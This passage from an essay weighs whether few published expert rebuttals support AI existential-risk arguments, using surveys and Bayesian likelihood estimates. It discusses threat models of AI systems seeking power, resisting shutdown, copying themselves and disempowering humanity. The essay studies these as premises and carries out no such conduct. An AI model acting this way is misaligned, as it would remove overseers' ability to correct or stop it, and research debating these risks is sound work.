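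Step 3 is easier to defend if it is limited to machine learning researchers, who have written few replies of this kind. Gallow, Müller and Thorstad are philosophers. Exceptions include Quintin Pope's long point-by-point answer to Yudkowsky, which he posted on LessWrong in 2023 while he was a doctoral student in machine learning. Whether most machine learning researchers' silence is evidence for the argument depends on whether they have studied it and what they would gain by replying.

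## Whether machine learning experts would know of a flaw

Augustine knew the works of Athanasius and Hilary, yet he missed what they say about the Synod of Sardica. Many machine learning researchers may know AI risk arguments in the same incomplete way. Most have probably heard that AI might kill everyone, but that is only the conclusion. To find a flaw, a researcher must have met a version that sets out the premises, must have studied it long enough to test them, and must have the skills that the faulty step calls for. If there is a flaw, the probability that a given researcher knows of it is therefore

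P(met a full version) × P(studied it, if met) × P(finds the flaw, if studied).

### Which steps call for machine learning

Carlsmith's six premises belong to several different subjects:

| Premise | Relevant expertise | What a machine learning researcher can add |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 | Machine learning, forecasting | Knowledge of what current methods can and cannot do |
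| There will be strong incentives to build them | Economics, politics | Some knowledge of what laboratories and customers want |
| Intended goals are much harder to instil than wrong ones that look attractive | Machine learning | Experiments on training |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power | Machine learning, decision theory, philosophy | Tests of existing systems |
| They will disempower humanity completely | Security, economics, political science | Knowledge of what the systems can do, but not of how institutions respond |
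| That will be a catastrophe | Ethics | Nothing in particular |

Machine learning researchers have a clear advantage only on the premise about instilling goals, and even there, many of them work on something else. Yampolskiy observes that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in AI safety. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced systems that nobody has built. The premise about power-seeking has mostly come from the philosophical approach, although the shutdown experiments Thorstad discusses are starting to make it an engineering question too.

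The premise about 2070 requires forecasting, and AI researchers are not obviously good at that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group was asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, and its combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, these researchers could easily overlook a serious mistake in the premise. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

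People who specialise in forecasting tend to give lower probabilities than AI experts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people chosen for their general forecasting skill) gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in a pilot study about whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters thought this 8 percent likely, and specialists in AI forecasting thought it 20 percent likely. Neither study shows which group is right. But if the AI experts are making a mistake about probabilities, they may find it hard to notice.

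Economists have not settled the other steps for machine learning experts either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components, but uses values chosen to fit AI experts' guesses, which range from 0 to almost 100 percent. It can show what follows from those guesses, but not whether they are reasonable.

### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether researchers know the argument. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Two thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship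 programme that supported the survey. The percentages fit a total of 86 people, so about 25 respondents apparently did not state their occupation. Any comparison with safety researchers therefore depends on seven or eight people.

Respondents rated how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence". The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. For the knowledge condition, the 21 percent is still more useful than the share who had heard of the term, because a researcher who has only heard the name can't check the step in the argument that depends on the concept.

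However, people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43 percent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. Many of them presumably do this in their work. Likewise, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so some respondents accepted roughly what instrumental convergence predicts without knowing the term. Conversely, someone can know the term well without having read an argument as complete as Carlsmith's.

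The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. For example, 41 percent of those who did not know much about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term well. The overall relationship is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variance. Even this weak correlation may be partly due to the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried.

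Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. An experiment within the survey gives little support to this idea. Respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology by a well-known writer, and their opinions barely changed. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, divided among four passages, reached the last third of the survey, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

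Whatever its cause, this pattern weakens the inference from silence. Researchers who think the risk is overstated have the most reason to rebut the argument, but they are also the least likely to know it well enough to find a flaw. They may not know there is anything to rebut, just as Martial may not have known there were Christians in Rome to write about.

Field also found that 78 percent of respondents (77 percent in some parts of the survey report) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This makes it less likely that rebuttals are missing because most researchers privately dismiss the argument and think it beneath an answer. Many researchers who publish no rebuttal may simply have no strong objection.

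That doesn't make their silence an endorsement of the argument. In the same sample, 43 percent said catastrophic risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. "Catastrophic risks" can also include people using AI as a weapon, which doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power. And a researcher can think a danger deserves attention without having tested any of the argument's premises. Advocates who cite missing rebuttals need evidence that experts tried to refute the argument and failed, which mild agreement doesn't provide.

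The response rate was low, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, machine learning researchers in general know even less about instrumental convergence than the respondents do, and may be less concerned.

### What researchers say when somebody asks

Surveys have a big advantage over silence because someone has asked the question. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to what extent people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought they largely did, and 74 people described the misunderstandings.

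Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, sorted these descriptions and found that the first three categories she listed amounted to one objection, that AI systems could do only a few well-specified tasks and nobody knew how to get from there to general intelligence. She took this seriously because it was about AI, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought. She gave less weight to comments about unemployment or about AI ruling over people, because these concerned social consequences that the relevant social scientists had not settled.

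So in 2016 dozens of researchers had an objection, and many of them probably wrote it down only because somebody asked. The objection is much weaker now, because general-purpose systems do a wide range of tasks. It also did not address the claim that such systems would be dangerous once they existed. Grace suspected that many respondents had misunderstood the disagreement and assumed that anyone worried about AI must expect dangerous systems soon.

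A public exchange in the same year shows how this can happen. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked other researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years. He wrote an article presenting this as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's brief response apologised for repeating a personal insult to Bostrom but did not address the argument. He may have understood the argument well, but his article is no evidence that he had looked for a flaw in its main steps, even though he was eminent in the field and had chosen to write about the book.

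Opinion had not changed much by 2023, when 55 percent of the 671 researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked thought that people's concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings. The question is too broad for the answers to be very informative, since "people's concerns" includes those based on Carlsmith's argument and those based on films about killer robots.

A more informative question in that survey listed eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent thought ten of them at least as likely as not. The exception was taking actions to attain power, the trait most important to Carlsmith's argument. Machine learning researchers therefore do express doubt about the power-seeking premise, and nobody has to infer this from what they leave out of their papers. Survey answers come without reasons, so they aren't careful rebuttals,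 but they show that there can be a good deal of disagreement even when few rebuttals are published.

In the same survey, only 7.6 percent of researchers said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and 10.3 percent about its social impacts. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

This could be because studying the argument tends to convince people, or because people who are already worried study it more. A researcher who finds it weak at first sight will usually go back to other work, so the group that knows the argument best includes fewer critics than it otherwise would. Similarly, the people who know most about a saint's legend are often devoted to the saint.

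Some critics may also be missing from the surveys. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that such refusals had distorted their results and found no large effect, though only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part.

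More recent evidence is patchier. The writer nablatheta reports in *My hobby* that, of 38 people asked at NeurIPS in 2024 what "AGI" stands for, only 63 percent could say "artificial general intelligence". The sample is tiny, and a person may know an idea without being able to expand its abbreviation. Still, probably few of those who couldn't answer had studied Carlsmith.

Prominent researchers seem to know much more. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, so even these researchers, who had clearly thought about the question, disagreed about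 it.

Concern has probably spread since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 percent of respondents to a different question said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Neither result shows what the researchers had read.

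A recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), did ask the audience of a public event at Harvard how much they had heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, with answers from "nothing at all" to "expert level". Unfortunately, it did not ask a large sample of machine learning researchers, whose answers would be better evidence than their knowledge of technical terms.

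### Why somebody might know anyway

Field's figures predate the publicity of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for the post. Other researchers backed the warning, among them Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). It must now be hard to work in machine learning without having heard that some colleagues fear a catastrophe.

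However, publicity mostly spreads the conclusion. A post about frightened insiders gives readers a reason to look for the argument but doesn't set out its premises. Those who started looking in September have had less than three months, which may not satisfy Goldberg's condition that the source has had enough time. By comparison, the canons of Nicaea had seventy years to reach Hippo. Even inside the field, ideas about general AI have spread "weirdly slowly", according to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

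A better reply is that a few well-informed readers are enough to find a flaw, whatever the average researcher knows. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey. About 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of advanced AI. If the same share holds for everyone invited, that makes about 2,000 people. Suppose only one in a hundred of these has studied a full version of the argument for years. That leaves 20, and if each had an independent one in ten chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

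This is a good argument about some flaws. Any reader could find an ambiguous word, a missing step or a false claim about current systems, and extra readers make it likelier that somebody will. But Carlsmith's premises are largely about systems that nobody has built. If one of them is false only for those systems, the 20 researchers all lack the same evidence, and adding another 20 will hardly help. They may be able to say that the premise lacks support, as several critics have, without being able to know that it is false. The shortage of critics in the informed group is another reason to doubt that its members' chances of finding a flaw are independent.

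### Estimates for the two groups

Judging by the surveys, an average machine learning researcher has a roughly 0.1 to 0.2 chance of having both met a full version of the argument and studied it. The lower figure is the share who had thought extensively about AI's social impacts, and the higher is the share who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The higher figure is generous, because knowing one concept is much less than studying six premises. Nobody has measured the chance that a researcher who had studied the argument would find a flaw. Since machine learning expertise helps with only some of the steps, 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable. Multiplying the two ranges gives a knowledge factor between 0.01 and 0.1.

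The best-informed group counts as knowing of a flaw if at least one member would know of it. Suppose the chance of this is 0.9 for a flaw that careful reading or present evidence could reveal, in line with the calculation for 20 researchers, and 0.2 for a premise that is false only of future systems. If a quarter of the serious flaws the argument might have are of the first kind, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.4. If three quarters are, it is about 0.7. A figure near 0.7 suits a reader who thinks the premises are mostly about logic and current training methods, and a figure near 0.4 suits one who thinks they are mostly predictions.

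These factors limit the evidence even if everyone who knew of a flaw would publish it and every reader would recognise it. One average researcher's silence could then multiply the odds in favour of the argument by at most 1.1, and the silence of the whole best-informed group could multiply them by between 1.7 and 3.3. Armstrong's percentages, even on the milder reading, require a factor of about 5. The silence of machine learning researchers alone could not provide that, but Armstrong was counting critics of every kind, including philosophers, who are better placed to find some of the flaws.

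## Whether experts who saw a flaw would publish it

Even these small factors depend on the assumption that every expert who knew of a flaw would publish a careful rebuttal. This is the mention condition, which Langlois and Seignobos thought safe to assume in only two cases. One was a list meant to be complete, such as the *Notitia dignitatum*. No machine learning paper is meant to list every flaw in AI risk arguments. Yampolskiy's survey comes closest, but he collected objections that people had already made, so he would have missed any that a researcher kept private.

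The other case is a fact so striking that the author could not have left it out. Human extinction might be striking enough, but it alarms only people who still find the argument convincing. A researcher who has found the flaw no longer fears this particular danger, and thinks she has merely noticed a mistake in someone else's reasoning. A doctor who discovers that a patient's fatal diagnosis was wrong will say so at once because the patient is relying on her, but hardly anyone is relying on a particular machine learning researcher's verdict on Carlsmith.

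Researchers have a better reason to reply if they expect the argument to affect their own work. More of them probably expect that now, after the publicity of 2026, but a few months is not long to write a careful paper and get it through review.

Critics who do feel obliged to answer may also do so in a form that advocates don't count. Swoboda and colleagues mention blog posts, opinion pieces, and posts on X and LinkedIn. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, discussed the risk in a 2024 interview with El País. A critic can disagree in an interview but hardly has room to restate six premises and show which one fails. Someone counting careful rebuttals would treat most such replies as silence.

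### How often researchers publish criticism

A historian would now count comparable facts. Here that means asking how often researchers publish the flaws they find in other people's work.

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined 330 leading journals and found that 207 accept letters or comments criticising their articles. In a random sample of 2,066 articles that those 207 journals published in 2018, only 39 (1.9 percent) had a published critique linked to them. Nobody knows how many of the 2,066 had a serious flaw. If one in ten did, and every critique identified a serious flaw, about 19 percent of the flawed articles received a critique.

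That figure would be too low for a famous argument. Most journal articles have few readers, and Hardwicke and colleagues counted only critiques that a journal had linked to the article's own page. Some journals also make criticism difficult. The New England Journal of Medicine, for example, limits letters to 175 words and accepts them for only three weeks. Still, one can't assume that a flaw in a published argument normally gets a published reply.

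Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues found, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right. But if authors nearly always say this, we learn little when an argument's defenders report that every criticism has failed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that machine learning's main conferences have no official way to publish refutations and cannot make authors correct or withdraw a paper. In one of their examples, a researcher discovered that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher announced this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, saying that the research community would not value one. In another, a paper had nearly 14,000 citations although its second author had said publicly that his co-author's results were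 not reproducible. Readers could learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet.

These errors were in ordinary machine learning papers that other researchers were building on. If experts don't write up even these errors, they are probably even less likely to write up a flaw in an argument that is partly philosophical.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a case in which critics did publish their objections. A paper in Nature and several conference papers had promoted the view that AI models would degrade rapidly as developers trained them on text and images made by earlier models. Critics, including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, replied that these studies had trained each new model only on the output of the previous one. When the critics used a more realistic mixture of real and generated data, they found little or no degradation.

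So machine learning researchers sometimes publish careful rebuttals of gloomy, well-publicised predictions about AI. In this case they could demonstrate the mistake with an experiment, which also gave them a normal research paper to publish. Experiments can also partly test Carlsmith's premise about how hard it is to instil the intended goals. A flaw in that premise is therefore more likely to be published than a flaw in the premise that AI systems would disempower humanity, which nobody can test in a laboratory.

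None of these examples can show how often experts publish the flaws they notice. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and they could list only errors that somebody had made public. To estimate how often researchers report errors, we would also need to count the errors they noticed but never reported.

It has also become easier to publish criticism. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Position Papers*, the 2026 conference would consider papers that argue for a viewpoint and would accept a wider range of methods in them. But these papers are supposed to be about what should be done, so a critic might have to do more than show that a premise lacks support. NeurIPS is also trying an official track for reproducibility studies, described in a separate call, but this is little help to a critic whose target contains no experiment to reproduce.

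### Why doubters stay quiet

The machine learning researcher David Krueger writes in his 2023 New Scientist comment, *Facing AI extinction*, that after several waves of hype ended in disappointment, most AI researchers stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence and worked on narrow tasks instead. When outsiders began to worry about the question, he says, researchers quickly dismissed them as ignorant and their concerns as science fiction. He adds that people often dismiss the risk because no safe experiment could show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

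Krueger is worried about extinction himself, so it is convenient for him to attribute his colleagues' doubts to culture. But if he is right, the argument from missing rebuttals is weaker, because researchers who consider a topic unscientific won't spend months refuting claims about it, even if the claims are false.

Krueger used to reason from silence himself. Before he joined the field, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". He took the experts' lack of concern as evidence against the arguments, whereas Armstrong took the failure of the experts' objections as evidence for them. Both men assumed that the experts had examined the arguments, but Krueger later concluded that many had not.

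Other researchers think taking part in the debate does harm. Scientific American quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected to its "baseless speculation about human extinction" and thought such talk distracted people from more urgent problems. Someone with this opinion may not want to draw more attention to the subject by writing a long reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer the survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

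Writing a careful rebuttal also differs from most of these researchers' usual work. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts and, according to Field, observed that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. In Field's survey, the respondents least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, so many of the people most inclined to disagree would have to study the argument before they could answer it.

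These reasons for silence affect the evidence in different ways. Being busy is mostly an individual matter, so although it lowers each researcher's chance of replying, somebody in a large enough group will have the time. Shared reasons, such as a reward system that gives little credit for refutations or a general opinion that the topic is not serious, affect nearly everyone at once.

### What worries AI researchers most

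A survey from University College London (UCL) shows that silence can mislead even when researchers have answered a question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers, invited 99,516 of them to take part in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words.

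The team sorted the answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent of answers mentioned existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues accurately report that 3 percent of researchers prioritised existential risk. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, presents the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continues "Our survey suggests not". This treats the other 97 percent as unconcerned because they didn't mention extinction, which is an argument from silence. The knowledge condition holds, since people know what worries them, but the mention condition fails because the question asked for only one thing.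 A researcher who was badly frightened of extinction, but slightly more frightened of people using AI to make weapons, would have written only about weapons.

Other results from the same survey show that such a question can miss a lot. Only 3.8 percent of answers mentioned inequality, but when asked, a large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others. The reasoning in the headline would wrongly imply that about 96 percent of researchers were unconcerned about inequality. Similarly, only 1.1 percent of answers mentioned training data, but more than 65 percent of respondents wanted some restriction on the text and images that companies may use for training.

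The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. Karanam acknowledges that another 4.0 percent of answers were about alignment and control. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment gives a total of up to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers were in more than one category.

Asking about extinction directly produces very different results. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 57.8 percent of researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. Thirty-eight percent gave at least a 10 percent chance.

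The two surveys are compatible. Suppose 38 percent of the UCL respondents would also have given extinction at least a 10 percent chance, and that everyone who mentioned existential risk was among them. Then only 9 percent of that group (3.4 out of every 38) mentioned it. If a researcher didn't mention extinction, the likelihood ratio would therefore be just 1.1, and the probability that they put the risk below 10 percent would rise from 62 to 64 percent.

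This calculation uses a figure from a different group of researchers, so it shows only how little the silence might mean. Direct questions also have problems. They prompt the respondent to think about extinction, and a person can write down "10 percent" without being worried in daily life. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of expressing concern. The survey's 2024 wave may allow a closer comparison, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists its results as still to come.

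The UCL survey does contain better evidence against widespread alarm. In it, 87 percent of researchers said that the benefits outweighed the risks or that the two were balanced, and only 9 percent said the risks were greater. This doesn't show that they dismissed extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

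### Asking the doubters

A better way to learn why people doubt the argument is to ask them and give them time to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that did this with 22 people over eight weeks in 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median forecast of a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were concerned experts, recommended by staff at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and by others in the effective altruism movement, and their median was 25 percent.

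The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged, with the sceptics at 0.12 percent and the concerned group at 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to anything they had heard during the project.

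The sceptics were as confident as the other group that powerful AI would exist by 2100. Their scepticism came from disagreements about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Several of these points bear directly on Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking and disempowerment. The sceptics also expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has.

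They also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps help much in predicting the future. This is a reason to give Carlsmith's conclusion a low probability, but it doesn't identify a step that fails. People who hold this view may never write a careful rebuttal, even if they have studied the argument for weeks and would gladly explain their doubts. The sceptics said they would change their forecasts if AI systems showed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Someone waiting for such evidence has little reason to publish a refutation.

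Neither the eleven sceptics nor the concerned group persuaded the other side. An advocate could still cite the sceptics' failure as evidence, because they worked hard on the question, which makes it a much fairer test than the silence of people who never looked. But a reader who counts that failure also has to count the concerned group's. The study is also too small to show how machine learning researchers would respond, and only two of the eleven sceptics were experts in the subject.

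### A worked estimate

Suppose the AI risk argument has a serious flaw, and each of 10,000 experts has an independent 0.001 chance of publishing a careful rebuttal that identifies it. This would be the case if one expert in a hundred knew of the flaw, the bottom of the range estimated from the surveys, and one in ten of those wrote it up. The chance that none of them would publish is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045.

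If experts saw a flaw, at least one of them would almost certainly publish it. Assuming a sound argument never draws a careful-looking rebuttal, complete silence would be about 22,000 times as likely if the argument were sound as if it were flawed.

Now suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some shared reason, such as a low opinion of the topic, would keep all 10,000 quiet. The chance of silence despite a flaw becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.000045, or just over 0.6, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A reader who began with even odds would be only 62 percent confident that the argument has no serious flaw. Replacing the 10,000 experts with all 165,226 authors in the UCL list would leave the ratio at about 1.7, because there would still be a 60 percent chance that a shared reason kept everyone quiet.

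The result also depends on two more inputs, one of which is whether anyone could find the flaw at all. With the estimate of 0.4 to 0.7 for the best-informed experts, the result of the first calculation is no longer nearly certain.

The other is that people also publish mistaken rebuttals, which can look careful to anyone who isn't able to check them. A norm against writing about the topic would suppress these too, just as a ban suppresses false rumours. Let

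- *k* be the chance that somebody would publish a correct rebuttal of a flawed argument if no shared reason kept them quiet,
- *s* be the chance of a shared reason that silences everyone, and
- *r* be the chance that, without such a reason, somebody would publish a mistaken but careful-looking rebuttal.

If *s* and *r* are the same for sound and flawed arguments, and mistaken rebuttals appear independently of correct ones, the likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is

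[s + (1 − s)(1 − r)] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − r)(1 − k)].

The last column of the table gives the probability that the argument has no serious flaw, starting from 50 percent.

| Correct rebuttal, if free to speak (*k*) | Shared reason (*s*) | Mistaken rebuttal (*r*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 0 | 0 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| Nearly 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 83% |
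| Nearly 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 | 62% |
| Nearly 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 88% |

Nobody has measured *s*, and 60 percent is only a judgement. Krueger's account and the poor rewards for refutation both support a high figure. The published replies to the predictions about degrading models support a lower one, at least for flaws that an experiment can reveal. Company researchers' incentives also support a lower figure. In the UCL survey, these researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and they would benefit from a convincing rebuttal, so one might expect them to publish it. But O'Donovan and colleagues warn that companies' interests are likely to encourage secrecy, which could keep their employees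 quiet.

A norm is also unlikely to silence everyone. If it only cut each expert's chance of publishing a rebuttal from 0.001 to 0.0001, ten thousand experts would still have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. With a 60 percent chance that the norm exists, the likelihood ratio would then be 4.5 instead of 1.7. This is the best case for treating the silence as substantial evidence. Allowing for flaws that nobody could yet know of reduces the ratio again, to between 1.5 and 2.2.

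All these figures apply to complete silence, and machine learning researchers have not been completely silent. Quintin Pope's long reply to Yudkowsky shows that any norm against replying does not prevent every reply.

For the silence to be strong evidence, with a ratio of 10, a shared reason for silence and an undiscoverable flaw would each need a probability of about 5 percent, and mistaken rebuttals would have to be rare. Advocates could come closer to meeting these conditions for the premises that researchers can test now. A funder might pay twenty machine learning researchers, including known doubters, to examine those premises for several months, and promise to publish every report whatever it concluded. If all twenty reported no serious flaw, they would resemble De Smedt's witnesses in court, who were asked about the allegation and answered. The adversarial collaboration is the closest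 example so far, and its sceptics said they were unconvinced.
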